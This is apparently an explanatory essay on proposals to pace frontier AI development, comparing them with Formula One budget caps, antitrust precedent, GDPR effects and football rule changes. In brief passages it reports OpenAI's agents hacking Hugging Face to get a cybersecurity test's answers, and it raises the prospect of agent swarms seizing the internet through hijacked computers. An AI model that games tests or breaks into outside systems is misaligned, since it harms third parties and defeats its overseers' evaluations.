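Formula One, the highest class of international motor racing, limits how much teams can spend on developing their cars. Teams design their own cars, and a team that spends more can usually build a faster one. By some estimates, the richest teams were spending more than $400 million a year by the late 2010s. In 2021 the sport's governing body, the FIA, limited each team to $145 million for a season of 21 races. The cap covers most of the spending that makes a car faster but excludes engines, marketing, and the pay of the drivers and the three best-paid executives.

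The FIA also rations aerodynamic testing, in which engineers try out new shapes on scale models in a wind tunnel or in computer simulations. Teams lower in the championship get more testing. Under the scale in force from 2022, the seventh-placed team gets the standard allowance of 320 wind-tunnel runs every eight weeks. The allowance falls by 5% of the standard for each place above seventh and rises by 5% for each place below. The champion gets 70%, or 224 runs, and the tenth-placed team gets 115%, or 368. The FIA recalculates the order halfway through each year.

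Red Bull broke the cost cap in the cap's first year, overspending by £1.86 million, or 1.6%. In October 2022 the FIA fined it $7 million and cut its aerodynamic testing by a tenth for 12 months. As the new champion, Red Bull was already limited to 70% of the standard testing allowance, so the penalty reduced this to 63%. Its driver Max Verstappen kept the 2021 title, which he had won in the last race of the season, more than ten months before the penalty. In 2023 Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races.

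That record does not prove that the penalty was too light, because engineers had presumably settled much of the 2023 car's design before the cut took effect. Red Bull fell to third in 2024, although the lost testing was only one of several possible reasons. A late penalty is a bigger problem in AI than in racing, where a team that breaks the rules has to compete again the next year under a handicap. If the first developer to reach some capability gains a lasting advantage, a penalty ten months later may come too late to matter, so inspectors would have to find the breach during training.

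A sliding scale for AI would give the developer with the best models the smallest allowance of computing power for research. This would weaken the incentive to race, because taking the lead would bring a tighter limit. But it would also help the followers catch up. If the leader were the most careful company, it would then have less time to spend on safety.

### Anthropic's proposal and its own shorter wait

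Amodei's essay of September 2026 gives two reasons for pacing AI development. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. The second is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

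Amodei does not propose to stop training. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models are worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two spent on them could greatly reduce the risk.

The September plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination between companies is legally difficult and will need government support.

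*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. The quick agreement fits Schelling's hockey example, but it is weak evidence because a company gives up nothing by welcoming a rule that does not yet exist.

In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Lifland (2026) quotes much of it in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they would have to disclose serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The government could block training, internal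 use or release through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

The power over internal use matters because a developer can use a model it never sells to build the next one faster, for example by having it write better research code than the previous model could. Under Amodei's "speed limit," a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

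Suppose a developer finishes a more capable model every 120 days. With no required wait, it can use its newest model for research for all 120 days before it finishes the next one. If it must wait 90 days before using each new model this way, it gets 30 days, and a 60-day wait leaves 60. It can still use older models during the wait, so the rule slows research without stopping it.

Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would leave 106 of the 120 days. Parekh notes that safety and security researchers can use the new model from the start, and that Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, not a permanent commitment.

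The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days fits the hockey player's problem, but it would also fit a company that chose the longest wait it could accept with almost no loss.

Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14 days, he thought 85 km/h would have been more accurate, and he thinks the driver has to stop.

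Lifland calls the legal wait a good first step, but estimates it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland also thinks it will take many years to make much more capable AI safe, while Amodei thinks an extra year or two could help a great deal.

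They differ on the kind of limit too. Amodei's fifth principle relies on capability thresholds, whereas Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Formula One similarly limits spending and wind-tunnel runs instead of judging whether a car has become too fast. Such a cap requires fewer contested judgements about whether a model is safe, but it would slow harmless research and doesn't reward a company for better safeguards.

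Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states may exceed, and says that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but adds that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned. Combining a legal minimum with liability would fix a weakness of fixed limits, because a company that had met the minimum would still save money by preventing harm it might have to pay for.

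### OpenAI's moving ceiling

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November 2026, the same day as Amodei's second essay. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. They also defend competition, which they say drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

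Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the labs would agree on limits that rise over time, with adequate safeguards required before each increase. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

A ceiling on capability stops the leading developer first, and its followers can catch up until they reach the ceiling too, whereas a waiting period delays them all by about the same time. The closer the leader is to the ceiling, the less it gains from speed.

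If a developer that proved its safeguards were good enough could move to a higher limit alone, companies would race to build convincing safeguards, and careful development would bring the reward that speed brings now. If the limit rose for everyone, a developer could leave the expensive safety research to its rivals and benefit from their success. The first arrangement creates better incentives, but it would put great pressure on whoever decided whether the safeguards were adequate.

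### Promises without penalties

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
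- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the people running the controls and receives reports from both sets of auditors.

None of the four layers limits the pace of development, so a developer could adopt all of them and still train its next model as quickly as its computers allowed. The signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law, but the accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as three instructions: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

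In the two-developer example, a promise with no penalty does not change the threshold of 20. The accord may still help with precautions that cost much less than 20. An outside audit is a small expense for any of the six companies, and a company will mind it less if its rivals pay for audits too. Breaking the promise would also be embarrassing if someone outside the company found out.

A stricter proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has been before the Senate since Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that refused would be barred from deploying its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day for doing so.

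The bill directly blocks developers that avoid the tests. It mostly leaves the decision about what to do with models that do badly to a permanent system, which the department would design and propose to Congress. Amodei's outline goes further, because the government could stop a dangerous model during training. That timing matters because a model may already have spent months helping to build the next one by the time its developer seeks permission to deploy it.

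### Why rivals may not simply agree to slow down

Developers could try to set a common limit themselves, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds outright, such as price fixing. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition. A company that loses a private antitrust lawsuit pays three times the damage it caused.

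Safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Two AI developers that agreed to delay their next models could therefore lose in court even if they proved that the delay prevented accidents.

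Judges have reason to be suspicious of agreements about the pace of technology, because companies have used them to avoid costly improvements. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduced pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel.

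Even companies that agree to do more than the law requires can attract investigators. In 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to meet stricter emission limits than the federal government wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation and closed it five months later without taking action. A cautious lawyer might conclude that an AI developer should never discuss release dates with a rival.

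Presidential approval does not remove the antitrust risk. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved. The companies that signed the White House accord promised to meet regularly to establish safety standards. Those meetings are probably lawful if they cover how to test a model, but an agreement on when to train the next model would be much harder to defend.

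For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One thought an ordinary standards body could handle such agreements under existing law, while another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A third doubted that agencies have the authority or expertise to trade off competition against safety. The Chamber, a business lobby, published the answers without names or a count, so they are more useful for their arguments than as a poll.

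A review letter also protects companies less than a statute would, because private plaintiffs and state governments can still sue. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, favour a bill to ensure that antitrust law does not deter companies from legitimate collaboration on AI security risks.

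An antitrust exemption for security work would not necessarily cover agreements to slow AI development. A developer that discovers how criminals are getting around its safeguards can warn its rivals without slowing anyone down. Congress exempted this kind of exchange in 2015, when it let companies share information about cyber threats but kept the bans on fixing prices and dividing markets. A similar exemption for AI would help developers respond to attacks, but an agreement to delay training would remain about as legally risky as before.

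A limit set by law avoids the antitrust problem because developers that obey a statute have not made an agreement with one another. Since *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court has also let rivals lobby together, even for laws that would reduce competition. So antitrust law is a good reason for companies to ask Congress to limit the pace of development instead of agreeing on a limit among themselves, but it does not excuse a company for failing to slow down on its own.

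### Who should set the limit

Karpf's essay, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the objection that AI companies should not be the ones to decide. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had complained more broadly in *Techlash* (2023) that when government stands back from a new industry, the companies write the rules to suit themselves. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

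Their suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown can be profitable without making anyone safer. Suppose each of two developers spends 30 a year on a new model just to keep up with the other. If they agree to skip a year, each saves 30, their customers get nothing new, and neither has to spend any of the savings on safety. A company that helped choose the limit could also set it just above its own best model, so that it restrained only a rival's next one.

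Amodei's plan partly addresses this problem. Under it, the government could block models, licensed outsiders or agencies would test them, and evaluators inside each company could report whether it was using the time as promised. Requiring better safeguards before training resumed would also address the case of the two developers that only saved their money. OpenAI's proposal is more vulnerable to this problem, at least at the start, because the labs would agree on the limits among themselves.

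Officials would make mistakes too. Lifland thinks disputes over which models to block are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor, and he sees many huge problems with giving the government the power to block them. He supports it anyway because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. This seems right, but the government's treatment of Anthropic after their dispute over military uses shows why officials should have to publish their reasons and companies should be able to appeal.

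Regulators will still need the companies' help, since few other people know how a frontier model is trained or which limits would be easy to evade. Formula One lets competitors influence the rules without controlling them. When its cost cap began, the ten teams held 10 of the 30 votes on the commission that considers rule changes, and the FIA and the sport's commercial owner held 10 each. The teams could argue for a looser cap but could not pass one alone, and the FIA's staff examined their accounts.

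## The case that markets already reward safety and new rules would protect incumbents

The proposals so far assume that a careful developer falls behind competitors unless a government helps it, and that officials can write rules that would help. Some critics reject the first assumption because they think staff and customers already reward safety. Others reject the second because they expect new rules mainly to shield the largest companies from competition.

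### The race to the top

Since its founding, Anthropic's strategy has relied on a "race to the top", in which a careful company shows that a precaution is practical and rivals copy it because they fear losing people or business. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Rivals can also adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

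Amodei compares the way markets reward safety to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it works through many separate decisions. It has an advantage over regulation, since an engineer choosing between two employers can often judge their precautions better than an official could.

Rivals have copied Anthropic. In September 2023 it published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published something similar that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. OpenAI also announced its embedded evaluators a month after Anthropic announced its own. But governments were pushing for similar measures both times. Britain had asked developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and the White House accord had called for outside auditors two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. Nobody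 knows how much of the copying was due to recruits.

Anthropic's caution about safety has not stopped it from growing. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a report that the company's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. But demand for its coding tools drove part of that growth, and customers might have bought equally good tools from a less careful company.

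In the two-developer example, being careful costs a developer 20. Suppose that a reputation for care attracts better staff, who are worth 8. A precaution that costs 5 is then worth taking, and rivals have reason to copy it, but a long delay that costs 20 is not. Employees seem to recognize this limit. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports on a letter whose signatories, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". If they could make slowing down profitable by choosing where to work, they would have had less need to ask for help.

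Amodei doesn't claim that the race to the top is enough. He calls the race to the bottom "very real", and he admits that a careful company gains influence by leading but also speeds up the whole field. In June 2026 he wrote that transparency laws and export controls on chips were "not enough", and he now wants legislation that would bind every frontier developer.

### What business customers will pay for

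Economic theory offers another reason to expect markets to reward safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer questions. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some reputation or pays a penalty. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

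The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with it over an access fee, decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and chooses how much to sell. An agency's cost per sale is

a + b/T^β, where T = k + n^ρ

Here *n* is the provider's safety training, *k* is the agency's own, and *T* is the total that counts for that agency. The cost with a perfectly trained model is *a*, and *b* measures how much the remaining accidents cost. A higher β means training reduces accidents faster. The exponent ρ is below one because the provider's general data suit an agency's work less well than the agency's own data.

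An agency adds training until one more unit costs as much as it saves. If the provider has not already done more than this, the total comes to

T = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of a unit of training and *A* is how strongly the agency's profit depends on its cost per sale. Competition matters through *A*. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, which makes safety more valuable to it than to the industry as a whole. Suppose there are five agencies, their services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), and β is 1. The formulas then give 53% more safety training than would maximise the industry's joint profit.

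Adding competitors can still make each agency less safe. Under the same assumptions, going from two agencies to five reduces the training behind each agency's chatbot by 17%, because each agency sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents.

The provider's training benefits every agency, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through fees. Suppose extra training would cost the provider 6 and be worth 1 to each of ten agencies. If bargaining gives the provider half of each agency's gain, it collects 5 and skips the training. The agencies would together pay 6, but each bargains separately, so they never make that deal. They can make up for some of the missing training themselves, but each then repeats work that the provider could have done once for all of them.

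Tsoy's results therefore don't support leaving the market alone. A moderate minimum standard for the provider's model can raise the industry's total profit, because it makes the provider do training that the agencies wanted anyway. A very strict standard can drive the provider out of the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one customer, weak safety rules could reduce safety, but Tsoy does not find this.

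The model also implies that making somebody in the supply chain pay for neglected harms matters more than choosing which company pays. If a law shifts some existing accident costs from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and the amount of safety training stays the same. New liability for harm that neither of them pays for now usually increases safety training. But it can reduce training if most of the new cost comes from accidents that training cannot prevent, because the companies then sell less and have less reason to invest in it.

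Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training. The provider also has no rival trying to build a more capable model first, so it gives up no competitive advantage by slowing down. In an appendix, Tsoy suggests that adding providers would lower fees without changing safety training, but those providers do not race either. Tsoy's model therefore explains well why a provider would fix a chatbot that embarrasses its customers, but it is a poor guide to whether a provider would hold back an AI model that could help someone build a weapon.

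### Harm to people who are not customers

Some companies pay more for an AI system they consider safer. Fortune (2026) reports that DoorDash, the delivery company, plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and send routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models, which are much cheaper. But DoorDash would pay extra only to protect its own secrets. It has no similar reason to pay for precautions that protect strangers.

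In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. In Tsoy's model, an accident affects safety spending only if it costs one of the provider's customers money, and this one happened before OpenAI had sold anyone access to those agents for that purpose.

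Even so, OpenAI reacted to the attack without a law requiring it to. Kahn reports that it paused parts of its training for two weeks and was still holding back some of its largest training runs in August while it added controls. This is some of the best evidence that a company's own interests can lead it to take expensive precautions, but it is hard to generalise from because the attack was very public and lawmakers were already discussing new rules. OpenAI also cited, as a second reason, the "critical" cybersecurity risks that an unreleased model posed under the company's own safety framework.

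Employees may care more than customers about harm to strangers, so the race to the top may cover some of what Tsoy's model leaves out. But this works only if employees know about the danger and the company needs them more than it needs the money it would lose by being careful.

### Rules as a barrier to entry

The objection that rules protect incumbents holds even if markets reward safety badly. Writing a safety framework, hiring auditors and reporting incidents cost roughly the same for a company with a hundred customers as for one with a million. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.03% of revenue for a company that earns $65 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million.

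A large company might therefore support a rule that makes nobody safer. If the rule costs it 3 units of profit but keeps out a competitor that would have taken 10, the company gains 7. This kind of regulatory capture can happen even when everyone is honest about the risks.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails. But in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he objects that a few dominant companies want to write them and decide how fast the technology advances. He calls their proposal "a wolf in sheep’s clothing, a cartel by any other name".

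Gomez's main precedent is credit rating. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating firms an official status without publishing how others could earn it. The firms collected their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. Gomez notes that only three firms held that status 25 years later, and that they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. (The commission had admitted a few others, but mergers brought the number back to three.) The precedent is relevant to the FRONTIER Act, which would have the government license the organisations that judge developers' precautions. It suggests that the criteria for a licence should be public and that developers should not choose who assesses them.

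David Sacks goes further and objects to requiring approval at all. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). In March 2026 he said that Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models" (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). By August he was calling the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, and warning that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval".

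Delay is a stronger objection to new rules than paperwork. A start-up with money for six months may not survive a four-month regulatory delay, while a large company can keep selling its previous model. The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* warns of "regulatory capture that cements one or two current leaders and blocks upstarts". The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares such capture to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics.

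### The conflict of interest

The leading developers have asked for rules just as cheaper rivals have begun to threaten their business. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights later that month. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models in blind tests of one kind of coding, at roughly 40% lower cost.

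That same day, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of the leading companies were converging on certification. Demis Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body overseen by the federal government, with voluntary reviews that could later become a condition of selling. Sam Altman wanted an international forum that would certify companies and countries. Axios noted that the big developers already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

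*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also points out that companies started asking for rules around the time their rivals became more competitive. The timing is suspicious, but the models that made rivals more competitive in 2026 also made AI more dangerous, so a sincere company would have started asking for rules at about the same time as a cynical one.

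The critics also have commercial interests. Gomez's company, Cohere, competes with the companies he criticises. More than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a July letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models (Su, 2026, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when more companies train and run models.

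If expensive audits protected incumbents, leading developers such as OpenAI should support them. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says that OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat bills requiring outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require. If Bores is right, OpenAI apparently expected the audits to cost it more than they would cost its rivals. That would be evidence against the idea that large developers welcome any regulation, though OpenAI may still prefer rules it has helped to write.

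### What Europe's data-protection law did

Since 25 May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has limited what companies, both small and large, may do with personal data. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. Economists have closely studied the regulation's effects on competition.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 of the most popular websites used for services such as advertising and counting visitors. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the average number of suppliers a website used for visitors in the EU fell 15%, from about 14 to 12. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated, measured by the sum of the squares of suppliers' market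 shares.

Two details suggest that the law caused the change. Websites that faced larger penalties dropped more suppliers, and the later version of the study, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that concentration rose mainly among suppliers that used personal data. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, when websites were again using about as many suppliers as before, but advertising, which regulators watched most closely, remained more concentrated.

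Compliance costs are only one possible reason small suppliers lost business. Johnson and colleagues also suggest that websites may prefer large suppliers for their better products. A website that has to cut suppliers will probably keep the ones it finds most useful, even if every supplier could afford to comply.

The effect on mobile apps seems to have been much larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to the law, and find that launches of new apps fell by about half afterwards. Using a model of how users choose apps and how developers decide to launch them, they estimate that the law reduced the benefit users get from apps by about a third in the long run.

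NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of successful new apps fell by more than 40%, nearly as much as the 47% fall in all new apps. Many of the missing apps may have been worthless, but developers often cannot tell in advance which app will succeed, so a cost that deters half of new apps also prevents many successful ones.

This study has a weaker design than the one on websites, because the law affected much of the app store at once and left no clearly separate comparison group. MediaPost's *GDPR Has A Chilling Effect On App Development, Paper States* quotes the underlying counts of 2.8 million apps in the last quarter of 2017 and about 32% fewer by the end of 2018. That period includes nearly five months before enforcement began. Some developers may have left early to avoid the law, but Google was also removing apps that broke its own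 rules. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though a fall in entry this large is hard to dismiss.

The law left fewer apps, but NBER notes that the remaining ones became less intrusive, which was the law's purpose. An AI safety rule could likewise be worth having if it prevented enough harm, even if it kept out some competitors.

### Exemptions for smaller developers

The GDPR and the proposed AI rules differ most clearly in whom they cover. An app made by one person falls under the GDPR if it handles Europeans' personal data, whereas California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on large AI developers. In an August 2026 post, Amodei cited that law's $500 million threshold in reply to the charge of regulatory capture. He wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". The company has supported tougher tests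 for frontier models than for others, and would slow the best models without restraining those catching up.

Rules could also apply only to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests. If a company has to spend $1 billion over three years before a rule applies, three years of the $20 million annual compliance bill would come to $60 million, or 6% of that spending. This is a real cost, but the computing power needed to reach the frontier keeps out far more competitors. Kahn similarly points out that restaurant chains cope with food-safety rules more easily than independent owners do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

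These replies answer most of the objection about paperwork, but they work less well for a challenger about to catch up. An exemption for models behind the frontier protects a small company only until it becomes a serious competitor, when it may face the full tests with a fraction of the leaders' staff. Amodei supports testing open-weight models too as they approach the frontier. One safety reason is that a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. But even a large open-weight developer could not obey some rules, such as a duty to monitor every user. Regulators could reduce both problems by setting deadlines for their own reviews and paying for smaller companies' tests.

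Exemptions also don't stop customers from avoiding small suppliers, as European websites did. The AI LEAD Act could make this more common, because it would give a hospital a reason to buy from a developer that can pay damages, even if a poorer one was more careful. Compulsory insurance might help, because a small developer with a good policy could pay damages as reliably as a large one, but only if an insurer would sell it that policy at an affordable price.

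## Whether competitors respond as rule-makers intend: evidence from sport

European websites responded to a privacy law by dropping some of their smaller suppliers, which was not the law's purpose. Competitors facing a new rule look for the strategy that now works best, which rule-makers may not have anticipated. Sport is useful for studying how often this happens, because leagues change their rules frequently and record the results in detail.

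In a chapter of a collection introduced by García, the economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta argues that sport is a useful laboratory. Data are abundant, the participants' goals are usually simple, the results are clear, and experienced professionals play for high stakes. Researchers also know the exact wording of a new rule and the day it took effect. Often they can compare the affected competition with one that the change did not affect, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose a football club commits three more fouls per league match after the league changes a rule, but also one more per match in a cup whose rules stayed the same. The new rule then probably accounts for only two of the three extra fouls.

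### Two points or three for a win

Football leagues used to give two points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss. England began giving three points for a win in 1981, and Spain and other European countries did the same in 1995. The leagues wanted teams to attack more, which they hoped would bring in fans.

Suppose the score is level late in a match. A team can defend and keep its one point, or make an all-out attack that will end in either a win or a loss. If the attack succeeds with probability q, it earns 2q points on average under the old rule, so attacking is better than defending only if q is more than a half. Under the new rule it earns 3q points on average, so attacking is better if q is more than a third. A team with a 40% chance of success should have defended before the change and attacked after it.

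The same rule gives a team that is ahead more to protect. If its opponents equalise and the match ends in a draw, the team now loses two points instead of one.

| | Two points for a win | Three points for a win |
|---|---|---|
| **Level team:** chance of success needed for an all-out attack to pay | More than 1/2 | More than 1/3 |
| **Leading team:** points lost if the match ends level | 1 | 2 |
| **Losing team:** points gained if the match ends level | 1 | 1 |

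The new rule can also make fouls worthwhile. Suppose a defender on the leading team can bring down an attacker, which lowers the chance of an equaliser by 20 percentage points but carries a risk of dismissal that loses the team 0.3 points on average. The lower chance of an equaliser gains the team 0.2 points on average under the old rule and 0.4 under the new one, so the foul is worthwhile only under the new rule.

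### Why studies of the three-point rule disagree

In Spain, the rule seems to have led teams to put more effort into attack but also to foul more. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, compared the league with a competition in which the same teams played for unchanged rewards. They found that the two effects cancelled out, so scoring did not change. Teams that were ahead used more defenders, scored fewer further goals and allowed their opponents fewer attempts. Attendance fell, and clubs that fouled heavily drew smaller crowds when they played away.

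Del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010), in *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, studied more serious offences, those that get a player sent off. Winning teams had 0.07 players sent off per match in the last season of the old rule and 0.13 in the first season of the new one, or roughly 27 dismissals in 380 matches and 60 in 462. Among losing teams the rate fell from 0.20 to 0.16. After allowing for the teams, the referees and the course of each match, the researchers found no clear change in the overall chance of a dismissal. The rule mainly shifted serious fouls towards teams with a lead to protect.

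This second study has no unaffected competition as a control, so another change in 1995 could have contributed. But it has the advantage of comparing consecutive seasons with similar players. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta compared the 1994/95 season with 1998/99 to give teams time to adapt, but by then football had also made tackling from behind a sending-off offence.

*Incentives and Outcomes in a Strategic Setting* (Moschini, 2010) found a more favourable result in data from 35 countries over 30 years. The three-point rule increased the expected number of goals and reduced the share of draws, and both effects were statistically significant.

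The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they measure different things. If a match ends 2–0 instead of 1–1, there is one fewer draw but no extra goal. *The Law of Unintended Consequences in Soccer*, which covers European leagues from 1990 to 1997, found fewer draws but no increase in goals. It also found that the teams whose tactics had produced the most draws changed the most. In Portugal, according to a study that del Corral and colleagues cite, favourites scored more after the rule change, while weaker teams defended more and scored less. An average over 35 countries can therefore rise even if the rule achieved nothing in Spain.

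Other differences come from the choice of comparison. For Germany alone, Csató and Winkelmann (2026), in *Encouraging offensive play*, list three conflicting results. One study compared league matches with cup matches and found that draws fell. Hon and Parinduri, in *Does the three-point rule make soccer more exciting?* (2016), found no evidence of more decisive matches or more goals. A third study concluded that the share of draws fluctuates too much from year to year to tell whether the rule had an effect. *Why the three-point rule failed to sufficiently reduce the number of draws* found effects in the expected direction two seasons before the rule began. Teams may have adapted early, or something else may have been making football more attacking, such as the 1992 ban on goalkeepers handling deliberate back passes. A simple before-and-after comparison would understate the rule's effect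 if teams adapted early, and overstate it if another change was responsible.

The rule probably reduced draws in many places, but its effect on goals is much less certain. The evidence that leading teams became more defensive is more consistent, since both Spanish studies and the German comparison with cup matches suggest this.

Shepotylo (2010) points out in *Three-Point-For-Win in Soccer* that awarding three points for a win also let teams gain by colluding. Two clubs that play each other twice earn two points each from two draws. If they secretly agree to win one match each, they earn three each. Under the old rule, they would have earned two either way.

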